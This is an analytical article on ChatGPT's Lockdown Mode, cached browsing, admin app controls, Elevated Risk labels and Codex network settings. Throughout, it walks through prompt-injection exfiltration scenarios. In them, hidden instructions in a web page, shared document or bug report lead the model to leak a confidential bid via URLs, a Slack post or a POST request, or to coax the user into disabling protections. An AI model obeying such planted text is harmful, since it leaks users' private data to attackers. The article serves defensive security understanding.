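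Lockdown Mode restricts file downloads because ChatGPT has to send out a request to get a file, and the address in that request can contain secret information. The restriction applies only to files that ChatGPT fetches itself. A user can still download a spreadsheet in her own browser and upload it for ChatGPT to analyse.

OpenAI's wording on images is vaguer than the rest. "May not display" could mean that the mode blocks images in ordinary answers, or only that they will sometimes fail to appear. The first reading fits the mode's purpose better, since only a ban would close the channel completely.

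While Lockdown Mode is on, personal accounts also lose shopping agents and Finances, the feature that connects ChatGPT to a user's bank accounts. In June, The Next Web and Mascellino both reported that users could not have Lockdown Mode on at the same time as Developer Mode, a setting for people who test their own connections to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not mention this conflict on the help page in December.

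### Why a stored page gives its owner no signal

When ChatGPT reads a stored copy of a page, it gets the text from OpenAI's network without contacting the website's server. The website's owner may see an earlier visit in the server log from the program that made the copy. The owner can't learn anything about the conversation from that visit, provided the program would have made the same visit whatever the user later typed.

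Cached browsing therefore closes the gap that Safe Url leaves. In the example of the hundred blog posts, the attacker's log looks the same whichever post the model opens. Because the attacker can see only one possible outcome, they learn log₂(1) = 0 bits.

This protection depends on how pages get into the cache. Many caches fill on demand. When someone requests a page that the cache lacks, it fetches the page from the website and keeps a copy. Such a cache would not protect the building firm's manager. If the model invented an address with her bid attached, the cache would not have that page, so it would request the address from the attacker's server and reveal the bid. The cache must therefore never fetch a page from a website in response to a request made in a conversation.

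If the system recorded the missing addresses and sent a crawler to visit them overnight, the attacker would still have the bid by morning. The schedule for refreshing old copies also has to be independent of conversations. If the cache gave priority to pages that ChatGPT had recently read, the blog's owner would see a new visit to post 42 before the other ninety-nine and could work out the two digits from that.

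Stored pages also tend to refer to images and scripts on the owner's server, so the cache has to keep copies of these or leave them out. Search terms need similar care, because a query to an outside search engine sends text from the conversation to the search company, though not directly to the attacker.

OpenAI has published more about what cached browsing prevents than about how it works. A diagram in the February announcement places ChatGPT and a "Private Web Cache" inside a secured boundary, with the public web and the attacker outside it. OpenAI says no live request leaves its controlled network during browsing, which rules out a fetch while ChatGPT is reading but doesn't explicitly rule out a later one. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement or the help page what fills the cache or when it is refreshed. The crawler behind Safe Url would be suitable because it has no access to conversations,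 but OpenAI doesn't say in either place whether it uses that crawler for the cache.

OpenAI warns that search results in Lockdown Mode may be limited, unavailable or stale. This is some indirect evidence that the cache does not fetch pages on demand, since missing or outdated pages would be less likely if it did.

How much a stale page matters depends on the question. The manager would hardly mind a month-old copy of a standard contract. But if she asked whether a supplier had gone bankrupt, a month-old page could give her the wrong answer without any obvious warning.

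### What stays on

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, manual file uploads, conversation sharing, or the setting that controls whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. Image generation remains available, and Codex keeps whatever network access the user has given it.

Image generation can stay on safely if the finished picture comes from OpenAI's own systems, because displaying it then sends no request to an outside website. Users share conversations deliberately. The training setting controls what OpenAI itself may do with a conversation, not whether an outsider can steal it. Lockdown Mode therefore doesn't keep chats out of training, and a user who wants that has to change the setting separately in her data controls.

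Manual uploads can bring both private data and hostile text into a conversation. But removing uploads would probably make the mode useless for its intended users, who want help with sensitive documents.

Memory can carry information from a protected chat into an unprotected one. If ChatGPT remembers the manager's bid from a chat in Lockdown Mode, and she later turns the mode off to do live research, the figure may be available to a model that can again send requests to websites. Planted instructions, like those Radware put in ChatGPT's memory for ZombieAgent, could carry over in the same way. Nobody has shown this sequence working against Lockdown Mode, but the mode itself does nothing to block it, so a cautious user should also review her memory settings.

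If a developer has given Codex's cloud agent internet access, that access stays on in Lockdown Mode, even though the developer might expect the mode to cover the whole account. Any passwords or keys in the code are as exposed as before.

OpenAI does not mention ordinary links on either list. As far as its documentation shows, ChatGPT can still include a link in an answer and the user can still click it. The user's own browser would then make the request, outside the network that Lockdown Mode controls. OpenAI says the mode builds on its existing protections against data theft through web addresses, so the usual warning about unverified links presumably still appears. Unlike the restriction on Canvas, that warning lets the user decide whether to open the link.

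### Turning the mode on, and off for one chat

A signed-in personal user opens Settings, selects Security, turns on Lockdown Mode under "Advanced security" and confirms. Self-serve Business accounts work the same way.

When Lockdown Mode is on, ChatGPT's website shows a "LOCKDOWN MODE" label in the message box. Users can turn the mode off for the current chat from this label or from the chat's menu, and it stays on for everything else. The menu also lets them turn it back on.

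This makes the mode easier to live with, since a user who had to open her account settings each time she wanted today's news might leave it off for good. But the switch applies to a whole chat, including whatever is already in it. Suppose the manager has uploaded her contract and finds that the stored web page is out of date. If she turns the mode off and asks again, the model can make live requests while the bid, and any hidden instruction ChatGPT has already read, are still in the conversation. Starting a new chat for the live search and leaving the contract out of it would be safer.

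An attacker might also try to persuade the user to turn off Lockdown Mode, which would work even if the model can't change the setting itself. A hidden instruction could lead ChatGPT to tell the manager that the comparison requires live access and that she should turn off Lockdown Mode for this chat. She would have reason to believe it, since the mode does cause some requests to fail. OpenAI's engineers warned in March about this kind of social engineering, but with the model as the target instead of the user.

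### Atlas and Dots

OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access. The help page does not include information on whether it affects the Atlas browser or Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026. The February announcement mentioned Atlas only in connection with the Elevated Risk labels.

Lockdown Mode presumably still lets people visit websites in Atlas, since a browser that could not open live pages would be of little use. It is less clear whether the ChatGPT agent inside the browser keeps working. OpenAI writes that the mode limits capabilities "in OpenAI products", and Agent Mode is one of the capabilities it disables, so a user could reasonably expect the agent in Atlas to stop working too. Separately, OpenAI says that the agent cannot run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and that it pauses on certain sensitive sites,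 such as those of banks, to make sure the user is watching. In a logged-out mode, it also stays out of the user's online accounts unless she specifically approves. These limits reduce the data a deceived agent can reach and some of what it can do, but they don't stop it from requesting live pages.

The question about Dots affects more people each month. A Dot has its own computer and works with the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. It starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and can keep working between conversations. OpenAI made Dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. They are also now on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An assistant that watches apartment listings and follows up on refunds combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

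Dots have their own safeguards. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) has section headings on a protected workspace for each Dot, rules that the user can set, and a separate check before a Dot acts, but none that refers to Lockdown Mode.

OpenAI has not documented how Lockdown Mode affects a Dot. Its restrictions on agents may not cover a Dot's internet access, since Codex is also an agent and Lockdown Mode does not restrict its network access. Until OpenAI documents the effect, it is safer to assume that a Dot can still reach the internet when Lockdown Mode is on. Users can pause a Dot while they work on something confidential, but if ChatGPT has saved a confidential detail to memory, the Dot may have that detail when it resumes.

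### The contract example in Lockdown Mode

Suppose the manager turns on Lockdown Mode before she uploads her draft. The upload works normally. When she asks for the comparison, ChatGPT looks for a stored copy of the page with the standard contract. If there is none, she has to save the contract herself and upload it. A stored copy contains the hidden instruction only if it was made after the attacker edited the page. The file she saves herself might contain it too.

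Even if the model reads the instruction and follows it, it cannot attach the bid to a page request that reaches the attacker, and opening post 42 on his blog leaves no trace in his log. Deep Research and Agent Mode are unavailable. ChatGPT cannot fetch a data file from his server, and if the restriction on images is a ban, it cannot load a picture from there either. The model could write code in Canvas that tries to send the bid, but the manager has no way to approve the connection. For the listed features, the protection does not depend on how the attacker words his text or how the model encodes the bid.

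He could still have the model put the bid in a link and present the link as a source, hoping she clicks it. Connected apps might give him another way to get the bid out, depending on her account and her firm's settings.

The hidden instruction can also distort the comparison. ChatGPT might tell the manager that an unusual penalty clause is standard, or fail to mention that her draft lacks a normal protection against late payment. An attacker working for the other side might prefer such an error to learning her price. No restriction on outgoing requests would prevent these errors, so the manager has to check the important clauses against the contracts.

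OpenAI says it designed the mode to "substantially reduce" the risk of data theft through prompt injection, but that some risk remains from enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" and newly discovered techniques. In November 2026, TechRadar reported in *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* that researchers had bypassed the mode and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

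### The dispute over its worth

Willison welcomed the mode in June, but concluded from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide "robust protection against sufficiently determined data exfiltration attacks".

The inference is sound. OpenAI says it disables some features in Lockdown Mode because it cannot give strong guarantees for them, and the same features run in ordinary ChatGPT. But Willison's claim is limited to determined attackers. Ordinary ChatGPT still has Safe Url and a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse many hidden instructions, and these may well stop a careless attempt.

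Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, did not contradict this in the statement that Willison quoted. He called the mode "an excellent tool" for people at elevated risk. His advice leaves most people on the default settings, which is reasonable only as long as few attackers use prompt injection.

CSO Online's *OpenAI’s Lockdown Mode is trying to solve the problem that it created* (9 June 2026) gave the harshest assessment, saying the mode "slightly reduces" exfiltration. That phrase is the article's own and does not come from the analysts and executives it quotes, some of whom defend the mode.

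Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research comes closest to the article's view. He calls the mode porous and correctly notes that it does not automatically disable every app in managed workspaces. This is the best argument for a low estimate, but it applies much less to personal accounts, where the mode itself blocks live access to outside services and write actions that conflict with its protections.

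Gogia also thought Lockdown Mode was inconsistent with OpenAI's help page, where the company said at the time that prompt injection was "not currently a major risk". He remarked that nobody builds a panic room for a house they believe is safe. The two positions are compatible, since a company can prepare for a danger that is still rare, but the sentence fit poorly on a page about a severe security setting. By December, OpenAI had replaced it with a description of prompt injection as a known risk when an AI system processes untrusted content.

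Tom Findling, the chief executive of Conifers.ai, thought it remained to be seen whether anyone could breach the mode. An unnamed executive at a security firm agreed and added that AI had broken out of almost every sandbox. Their caution was reasonable for a product that had reached most users only days earlier, and the bypass in November supported it. The sandbox comparison fits Canvas better than cached browsing. Canvas code runs in an environment that has to contain it, and such environments do have flaws. Cached browsing gives an attacker less to work with because the system doesn't make the outside request.

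CSO Online also argues that people will leak data even if the mode works perfectly. In its example, an employee of a listed American company asks an agent for the coming quarter's revenue. The agent finds the figures in internal documents, and the employee pastes them into an email to investors, which breaks the rules on selective disclosure. This could happen, and it is a reason to control which documents an employee's agent can open. But no outsider has planted an instruction and no attacker receives anything, so the example has no bearing on how well Lockdown Mode prevents theft through prompt injection. The article also cites the theft of Instagram users' data after Meta let an AI agent handle password changes. That case concerns the authority a company gives an agent, which a limit on web requests would not address.

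The people quoted disagree most sharply over whether companies need OpenAI's help at all. Erik Avakian of Info-Tech Research Group thinks they do not, because security teams have long divided networks into separate zones and restricted what each user and program can reach. Dennis Xu of Gartner replies, in effect, that only OpenAI can control traffic between its servers and the rest of the internet. Xu's argument is stronger, since an employer's own filters could not detect ShadowLeak. Avakian's methods can keep a document away from ChatGPT, but they do not help once an employee has uploaded it.

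Flavio Villanustre, the security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, gives reasons that support Xu, although CSO Online presents him as another doubter. He says customers have only partial control over what a hosted model can contact, and that Lockdown Mode "seems to be the answer to that". He considers it safest for a company to run AI on its own machines, but impractical for most. Nader Henein, also of Gartner, expects organisations with extreme concerns to run AI on their own machines, and he believes OpenAI built the mode for a narrow group, mainly governments handling unclassified material. That may describe some of the February customers, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision, five days before the article appeared, to offer the mode to people with free accounts.

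Several of the others worried more about administration than security. A company that uses AI from four suppliers may have to manage four different lockdown modes, because OpenAI's won't cover the other suppliers' products. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, expects this to add to IT departments' work, though he still considers the mode an incremental improvement. Justin Greis of the consulting firm Acceligence wants administrators to be able to adjust the mode by connector, model or region. More options would make it useful to more companies, but administrators could reopen a channel by mistake each time they add an exception.

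CSO Online gives no measurement to support "slightly", and OpenAI gives none for "substantially". The known attacks provide a rough test. On a personal account, Lockdown Mode would have stopped data from leaving in the image leak of 2023, Tenable's trick with Bing addresses, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, assuming that it does ban outside images. This test somewhat overstates the protection, since OpenAI knew about these attacks when it chose what to turn off, and new attackers will look for whatever it left on. Even so, "slightly" is too low an estimate for a personal account, though it may be fair for a managed workspace whose administrators still let a dozen apps send messages.

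## Connected apps and administrator settings under Lockdown Mode

Apps are the main exception to Lockdown Mode's strict limits on contact with outside services. ChatGPT can read a stored copy of a public web page instead of visiting the website, but mailboxes and company file stores are private and change throughout the day, so it normally has to contact the outside service to read them. It always has to do so to post a message or book a meeting. OpenAI left apps available to organisations because some critical workflows rely on them. A firm whose staff use ChatGPT mainly to search their own documents would be unlikely to turn on a setting that blocked those searches.

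Even when ChatGPT only reads from an app, it sends the app some data. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, an app may use relevant context from the conversation and, if memory is on, from what ChatGPT remembers about the user. If the manager at the building firm asks ChatGPT to find files about a tender, her search terms go to the company that stores the files. This is harmless because that company already holds the files, but it would be a leak if the app's developer were the attacker.

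### Personal accounts and managed workspaces

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and write actions when these conflict with its protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* described the same blocks in June without this condition. OpenAI does not list which actions are still allowed, so a user who depends on a particular app should test what still works.

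Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* reported that, at the time of the June release, personal accounts could also still use synced data, meaning content from an outside service that OpenAI had indexed in advance. By December, OpenAI no longer mentioned this option for personal accounts on its help page.

Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app in managed workspaces. OpenAI tells administrators to enable only the trusted apps and actions that protected members need. In December 2025, apps were off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Since summer 2026, new workspaces on these plans have started with a set of popular apps turned on, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026). If administrators don't review that set, protected members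 may have access to apps that nobody chose with Lockdown Mode in mind.

### Setting up a Lockdown Mode role

A role is a reusable set of permissions that an organisation gives to people or groups. OpenAI's page on Lockdown Mode speaks loosely of administrators creating one, but according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, only a workspace owner can create or assign custom roles. The setup has five steps:

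1. In the workspace settings, the owner opens "Permissions & roles", creates a custom role and names it.
2. She designates it as a Lockdown Mode role.
3. She assigns groups to the role or, where the workspace allows it, individual members.
4. She selects the apps that people with the role may use.
5. For each app, she or an administrator enables particular read actions and write actions, and decides what happens to actions that the app gains later.

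OpenAI advises reviewing the apps and actions before assigning the role. Changes can take up to five minutes to apply.

The setting for actions added later is easy to overlook. If an administrator enables all of an app's read and write actions, ChatGPT also selects a setting that automatically enables any new ones. OpenAI does add actions to existing apps. In March 2026 it added write actions to its Google and Microsoft apps, but left them off until administrators enabled them. In June it let workspaces enable Slack actions such as uploading a file, joining a channel or changing a user's profile. An administrator who had approved Slack only for searching would have had good reason to reconsider. The safest option is to disable new actions until someone has reviewed them. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* adds that some apps have no controls for individual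 actions, so the administrator must allow or refuse the whole app.

### When another role grants the same capability

Since August 2026, a member has had a permission if any of her ordinary roles grants it, even if another role has it switched off. ChatGPT evaluates Lockdown Mode separately, and Lockdown Mode's restrictions override the permissions from ordinary roles.

Suppose the manager belongs to an estimating group whose role allows live web search, and the owner then gives her a Lockdown Mode role. Live search stops working for her, and adding another ordinary role won't restore it. The owner has to remove her, or her group, from the Lockdown Mode role. A security setting should override other roles in this way, because people in large organisations collect roles from many overlapping groups and nobody is likely to check every combination.

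The rule is less clear for individual apps. OpenAI writes that a Lockdown Mode role can restrict some app behaviour, depending on workspace settings. It does not explain whether leaving Slack off that role's list blocks Slack for a member whose other role includes it. If an omission does not count as a restriction, the ordinary rule would apply and the member would keep Slack. The administrator can check by asking a protected member to try the app.

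A member can also lose Lockdown Mode by accident. Some workspaces have dynamic groups, and a person who leaves one loses any role she held through it. If the manager has Lockdown Mode only through such a group, changing departments could remove it.

An employee could use a personal ChatGPT account, where the employer's roles do not apply. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to stop people from connecting work accounts to ChatGPT workspaces outside the organisation. That restriction covers only certain apps and leaves existing connections in place.

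### OpenAI's risk grading

OpenAI grades apps and actions to help administrators choose. It has two grades, high and medium, and calls nothing low risk.

| App or action | Grade | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any read or write action in an untrusted app | High | The app's operator receives whatever ChatGPT sends |
| Write action in a trusted app, with broad or uncertain visibility | High | An attacker may be able to see the result |
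| Write action in a trusted app, with limited visibility | Medium, but riskier than reading | More people may see the result than the administrator expects |
| Read action in a trusted app | Medium | It supplies private data that another channel could carry out |
| Source that an administrator has indexed | Medium | It can still expose private data, though with fewer live requests |

A read action can supply a secret, while a write action can also deliver it to someone. IT Brief Australia gave the same reasoning at the launch, reporting that writing is inherently riskier because it creates a side effect that someone can observe. The grade therefore depends on who might observe it. For example, only the manager sees a draft email that ChatGPT saves in her own mailbox, but the recipient also sees it if ChatGPT sends it.

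The distinction between reading and writing matters little for an untrusted app, because a search request can contain the bid just as a message can, and the request goes straight to the app's operator. The whitepaper applies similar reasoning to custom apps, which run on servers outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI screens these apps in several ways but does not certify them, and it advises organisations to treat any data sent to one as shared externally.

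A trusted app can contain untrusted content, as ShadowLeak showed with Gmail. A single read action in such an app can bring in both private data and a hidden instruction, which are two parts of the lethal trifecta.

Reading a file may also leak information. Some services could let a file's owner see when someone opens it. An attacker who had shared a hundred files with the manager could then learn two digits from which file the model opened, as in the blog post example. This route is hypothetical and much more awkward than sending a message, so OpenAI is right to rate trusted read actions as less risky than write actions.

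The grade for indexed sources is largely out of date. Indexing company documents worked roughly like cached browsing for web pages. OpenAI refreshed the indexed copies hourly, regardless of what users asked. It ended synced connections authorised by individual users in August 2026 and those managed by administrators on 16 October, directing customers to the live apps instead. The help page still listed indexed sources in early December. For most document searches, administrators now have to choose between allowing a live read action and giving no access at all.

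### A shared drive and a channel that outsiders can see

Suppose the building firm lets protected members read its shared drive and post in Slack. Both apps are trustworthy, and each permission has an ordinary purpose. The Slack channel for one project includes several subcontractors, one of whom also works with a rival bidder.

The manager asks ChatGPT to read the suppliers' latest documents and post a progress note in that channel. The rival's contact has planted an instruction in one of the documents to look up the firm's bid and include the figure in the note. ChatGPT can find the bid because the manager has permission to open it. If the model follows the instruction, it posts the $4.2 million figure in the channel, where the contact reads it.

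Lockdown Mode is not designed to stop the figure from being sent in a message to a service that the administrator allowed.

OpenAI's grading would have shown the danger, because posting where outsiders can read is a high-risk write action. Posting in a channel limited to the firm's own estimators would be medium risk. But if someone later invited a subcontractor to that channel, the risk would rise without any change in ChatGPT's settings.

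Removing the permission to post would close this route even if the model still read the hostile document. Removing access to the drive would help less, because the model could still post the contents of any contract the manager had uploaded.

OpenAI lists sending a message as an action that may need extra review. But the manager asked for the post, so she would expect an approval prompt and could easily miss one wrong figure in an otherwise normal note.

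### Narrowing an action instead of removing it

Parameter constraints give enterprise administrators stronger control by fixing which values an action will accept. An administrator can limit an email action to recipients at an approved domain, or stop ChatGPT from sharing files outside the company. OpenAI enforces these rules deterministically, so they firmly block some actions while the app stays connected.

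However, a rule about recipients does not limit what a message contains. An address at the firm's own domain might also belong to a mailing list with outside members, who would then receive the bid without the message breaking the rule.

In Enterprise workspaces with the relevant controls, administrators can also block ChatGPT from reading whole shared drives in Google Drive, but not single folders or files. If the bid is on the same drive as the suppliers' documents, the firm would have to move the bid to a drive that ChatGPT cannot read.

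### What the setting no longer guarantees

The restrictions on browsing, Deep Research and the other built-in features don't depend on an administrator's judgement. Once an administrator enables apps, protection also depends on her decisions about which developers to trust, who can see the result of each write action, how much data the model can reach and whether new actions need a review. The software enforces these decisions but cannot check whether they are safe.

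These judgements can be hard to make from ChatGPT's settings alone. OpenAI does not define a trusted app on its help page, but it advises leaving write actions off unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. For Slack, the administrator may need to ask whoever manages it which channels have guests, and ask again when the membership changes. Because protection depends on these choices, it can differ greatly between two organisations that both put their executives in Lockdown Mode.

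### What the Compliance Platform records

OpenAI offers eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces a Compliance Platform, which exports activity records for audits and investigations. OpenAI says customers can connect it to their own security-monitoring tools. The platform is separate from Lockdown Mode, and turning on the mode does not by itself change which records are available.

The log format in the whitepaper includes the time, the user, the app and usually the conversation for each app request. Separate entries record what ChatGPT sent to the app and what the app returned. In the building firm's case, an investigator could see the search of the shared drive and then the Slack post containing the bid. Coverage varies by app, so the firm should check beforehand that both apps produce these records.

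The records would help the firm find out what leaked, delete the post, disable the Slack action and look for other conversations that read the same document. They would not have stopped the message, and the subcontractor could read the channel within a minute. OpenAI aims to put 99% of events into a log file within 30 minutes, and someone would then have to check the file.

OpenAI keeps the log files for 30 days, and they do not include activity from before a customer started using the platform. If a firm loses a tender in March and suspects that information leaked in January, it will have the January logs only if it was already downloading them.

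## What the Elevated Risk labels tell users

An Elevated Risk label marks a feature that OpenAI does not consider fully protected. Users can still decide whether to use the feature, whereas Lockdown Mode and an administrator's app settings take some choices away from them.

### A label belongs to a feature

OpenAI uses the labels mainly for features that connect to a network. OpenAI's help article *Elevated Risk labels* shows an orange icon with an exclamation mark inside a shield. A "Learn more" link usually leads to guidance about the feature. According to the article, the most common risk is prompt injection.

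The label on a feature stays the same whether a web page is harmless or hostile. Some early reports got this wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) described a label that warns users before actions such as opening external links. An unsigned summary, *OpenAI Adds Lockdown Mode & Risk Labels to ChatGPT* (2026), described labels that automatically flag suspicious user inputs or model outputs. OpenAI's announcement supports neither description. eWeek may have confused the label with ChatGPT's separate request to confirm unverified links. The summary's error is more dangerous because anyone who believed it could assume that an unlabeled answer is safe.

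OpenAI also offers labelled features on an "optional and early access basis", outside the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. How much protection a customer loses depends on the contract, but a firm should know about the exclusion before it turns on a labelled feature for its staff.

### Which features carry a label

OpenAI's help article doesn't list the features that carry the label and gives only one example, network access in Codex. Readers have to find the others in each product's documentation. The Codex entries below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Codex Chrome extension*, and the developer mode entry comes from its *ChatGPT Developer mode*, all as of June 2026. The desktop app entries come from the September version of OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a page partly in Chinese.

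| Feature | What the user allows | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access for Codex in the cloud | Web requests while the agent works | Label |
| Network access for Codex on the user's computer | Web requests by the commands Codex runs | Label |
| Codex with no sandbox and no approvals | Any command, without asking | Label |
| "Always allow browser content" in the Chrome extension | Use of websites without asking about each new one | Label |
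| Browser history in the Chrome extension | Reading the user's history for a particular request | Label |
| ChatGPT developer mode | Connections to custom tools that can read and write | Label |
| Auto-review in the desktop app | An AI reviewer deciding on requests for more access | Warning with a link about "elevated risks" |
| Full access in the desktop app | Changes to any file, and commands that use the network | Warning with a link about "elevated risks" |
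| "Allow all actions" for a connected app | Any supported action without another prompt | The words "elevated risk" and a link to the help article |

The last three entries are borderline, because the documentation uses the phrase without showing the label itself.

OpenAI has apparently added labels since February, because its first list covered existing features and the Chrome extension seems to be newer. *Codex for Chrome* (Vaughan, 2026), which explained the extension to developers in early May, pointed out that it works with the user's full Chrome identity, including signed-in accounts, so a hostile page can reach an agent that already has access to the user's email or customer records. Browser history has its own label because it can contain internal web addresses and search terms that Codex might copy somewhere unintended. Users cannot approve history access permanently.

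Atlas lost its labels when OpenAI withdrew the product. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* states that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026 and its agent functions would move into ChatGPT and Codex. The February announcement didn't name the Atlas features that had a label. In June, OpenAI's help page for the Atlas agent described its risks and safeguards without using the term "Elevated Risk". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that ChatGPT's older agent mode is no longer available either, though the Lockdown Mode help page still lists it among the features that Lockdown Mode disables.

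A warning on developer mode matters less than it used to. The mode lets people connect ChatGPT to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI systems outside tools. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that users no longer have to turn the mode on first. They tick a box marked "I understand and want to continue" for each server they add. This puts the warning closer to the decision to add a particular server, which is useful because one server may be far more dangerous than another.

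Pulse 2.0 reported in June that turning on either developer mode or Lockdown Mode automatically turned the other off. If a custom server no longer requires developer mode, that rule may not keep it out of an account in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI doesn't mention Lockdown Mode in its instructions for adding servers.

None of these changes removed a label because a feature had become safer. The help article has no record of changes, so a user who turned on a feature last spring cannot easily find out whether OpenAI has labelled it since.

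### Codex internet access

Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a developer who has the mode on still has to rely on the label and the Codex settings.

Suppose a developer at the building firm uses Codex to maintain the firm's estimating program, and a test file contains the $4.2 million bid. A stranger files a bug report with an instruction hidden in it. In a similar example from OpenAI's documentation, the bug report leads Codex to run a command that sends the project's most recent change to an outside server. Willison called the result "instant exfiltration" when he wrote about the settings in June 2025.

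Eight months before the labels were introduced, the settings screen already had a warning that internet access "exposes your environment to security risks", including prompt injection. OpenAI also lists malware, vulnerable software and material with licence restrictions as risks. The February release added a standard name and icon to the warning.

The controls on the same screen do more than the warning does. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its page on agent internet access, described these controls in September.

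Internet access is off by default while the agent works, and leaving it off completely prevents the theft in the example. The developer turns it on separately for each environment, the saved setup for a coding project, so turning it on for a public website's code does not expose the estimating program. In a safety document for one of its Codex models, OpenAI argues that users need this choice because some tasks were impossible without internet access.

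A developer who turns on internet access can start with an empty domain allowlist, use a preset called "Common dependencies", or allow every site. The preset contains about 70 domains that programmers commonly use to download software, and she can add others. If the stranger's server is not on the list, Codex cannot send the bid there.

An allowlist is only as safe as the sites on it, and some domains in Codex's preset, such as github.com, host material from anyone who opens an account. PromptArmor warns that the preset leaves several ways for data to get out and that attacks researchers have demonstrated through them still work. OpenAI rejected a list of well-known sites for ChatGPT's browsing partly because such sites can redirect a request elsewhere. OpenAI has a better reason to use an allowlist in Codex, where a project may need only two or three sites, but that reason favors the empty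 list over the preset.

Every web request has a method that indicates its purpose. The developer can limit Codex to GET (which fetches a page or file), HEAD (which fetches information about it) and OPTIONS (which checks what the server accepts). Codex then blocks other methods, such as POST, which normally sends data, and DELETE. This would stop the command in OpenAI's example, which uses POST, but a GET request could still carry the bid in its web address.

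The allowlist and the method limit work better together. If Codex can upload to an approved site where anyone can publish, an attacker may be able to collect the bid there. Limiting Codex to GET requests means the attacker needs an approved site where he can see what Codex requested, which is harder to find.

In the cloud, passwords and keys that the developer stores in the environment's secrets setting are also available only while setup scripts run, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. This protects a database password stored there, but it doesn't protect the bid in the test file or a password typed into the code.

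The settings are easier to misread on the developer's own computer. Commands that Codex runs there have no network access by default. If she turns access on and changes nothing else, they can reach the whole internet. To enforce a list of sites, she has to turn on a separate feature, the network proxy. The proxy allows no outside sites by default, and a rule that blocks a site overrides any rule that allows it. Turning on the proxy has no effect while network access is off.

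Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, much as ChatGPT reads stored pages in Lockdown Mode. But when a user gives Codex full access to her computer, search switches to live results unless she chooses otherwise. Full access also removes the sandbox, though she may think it only stops the approval prompts.

### When OpenAI removes a label

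In February, OpenAI promised to remove a label once it determined that security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The help article uses weaker wording, stating that OpenAI "may" remove a label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated for users". This wording was the same in June and September.

Neither text gives a threshold or a test for removing a label. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept one successful attack in a hundred attempts or only one in a million, who would carry out the test attacks, or whether better model training alone could be enough. The phrase "general use" suggests that OpenAI could remove a label while the feature was still too dangerous for a bank or a government office.

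The standard cannot require an end to prompt injection, which OpenAI considers "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Volvoikar, 2025, *OpenAI Confirms AI-Powered Browsers Leave You Vulnerable to Hackers*). OpenAI must therefore judge some remaining risk acceptable at some point, and it has a commercial reason to do so early, because labels probably discourage some people from using its features.

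A passing test result could also go out of date. OpenAI strengthened the Atlas agent after its own automated attack testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections. If it had removed a label a month earlier, it would have had reason to restore it. OpenAI allows for this by saying it will keep updating which features carry a label. If it also published the attack success rate for each labelled feature, and measured it again after major changes, customers could judge for themselves whether a label should be removed.

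### How people respond to security warnings

Web browsers have shown security warnings for much longer than AI agents have. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) used data that Chrome and Firefox collected automatically to study how people responded to more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's encrypted connection and 70.2% of Chrome's.

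The study contradicts the common belief that everyone ignores warnings. The gap between the two browsers also suggests that design matters a great deal, although their users may differ in other ways. But a browser warning usually interrupts someone on the way to a particular site, and when the site is malicious, turning back is the right choice. The right response to an Elevated Risk label is less obvious, because a developer may have good reason to give Codex internet access. The number of people who continue past the label would therefore be a poor measure of whether it works. The number of them who then choose a short allowlist would be more useful.

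Warnings become less effective when people see them repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues measured people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed the same warnings over five working days. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about the apps' permissions, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

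OpenAI plans to use one consistent label everywhere. A familiar icon is easier to recognise, but people also stop noticing familiar things. This effect is probably small while the labels appear on settings screens that most users open a few times a year. It would grow if OpenAI labelled many more features or showed the icon in every conversation.

Approval prompts appear far more often, and evidence from coding agents suggests that people tire of them. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent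 more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which works better for coding mistakes than for data theft, because a leak may be over before anyone sees it.

Neither Anthropic study tested a label like OpenAI's, and coders are not typical ChatGPT users. Still, the two studies and the browser research suggest that a rare, well-designed warning can influence a decision, and that frequent requests for approval will protect people less and less.

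### Informed choice and its limits

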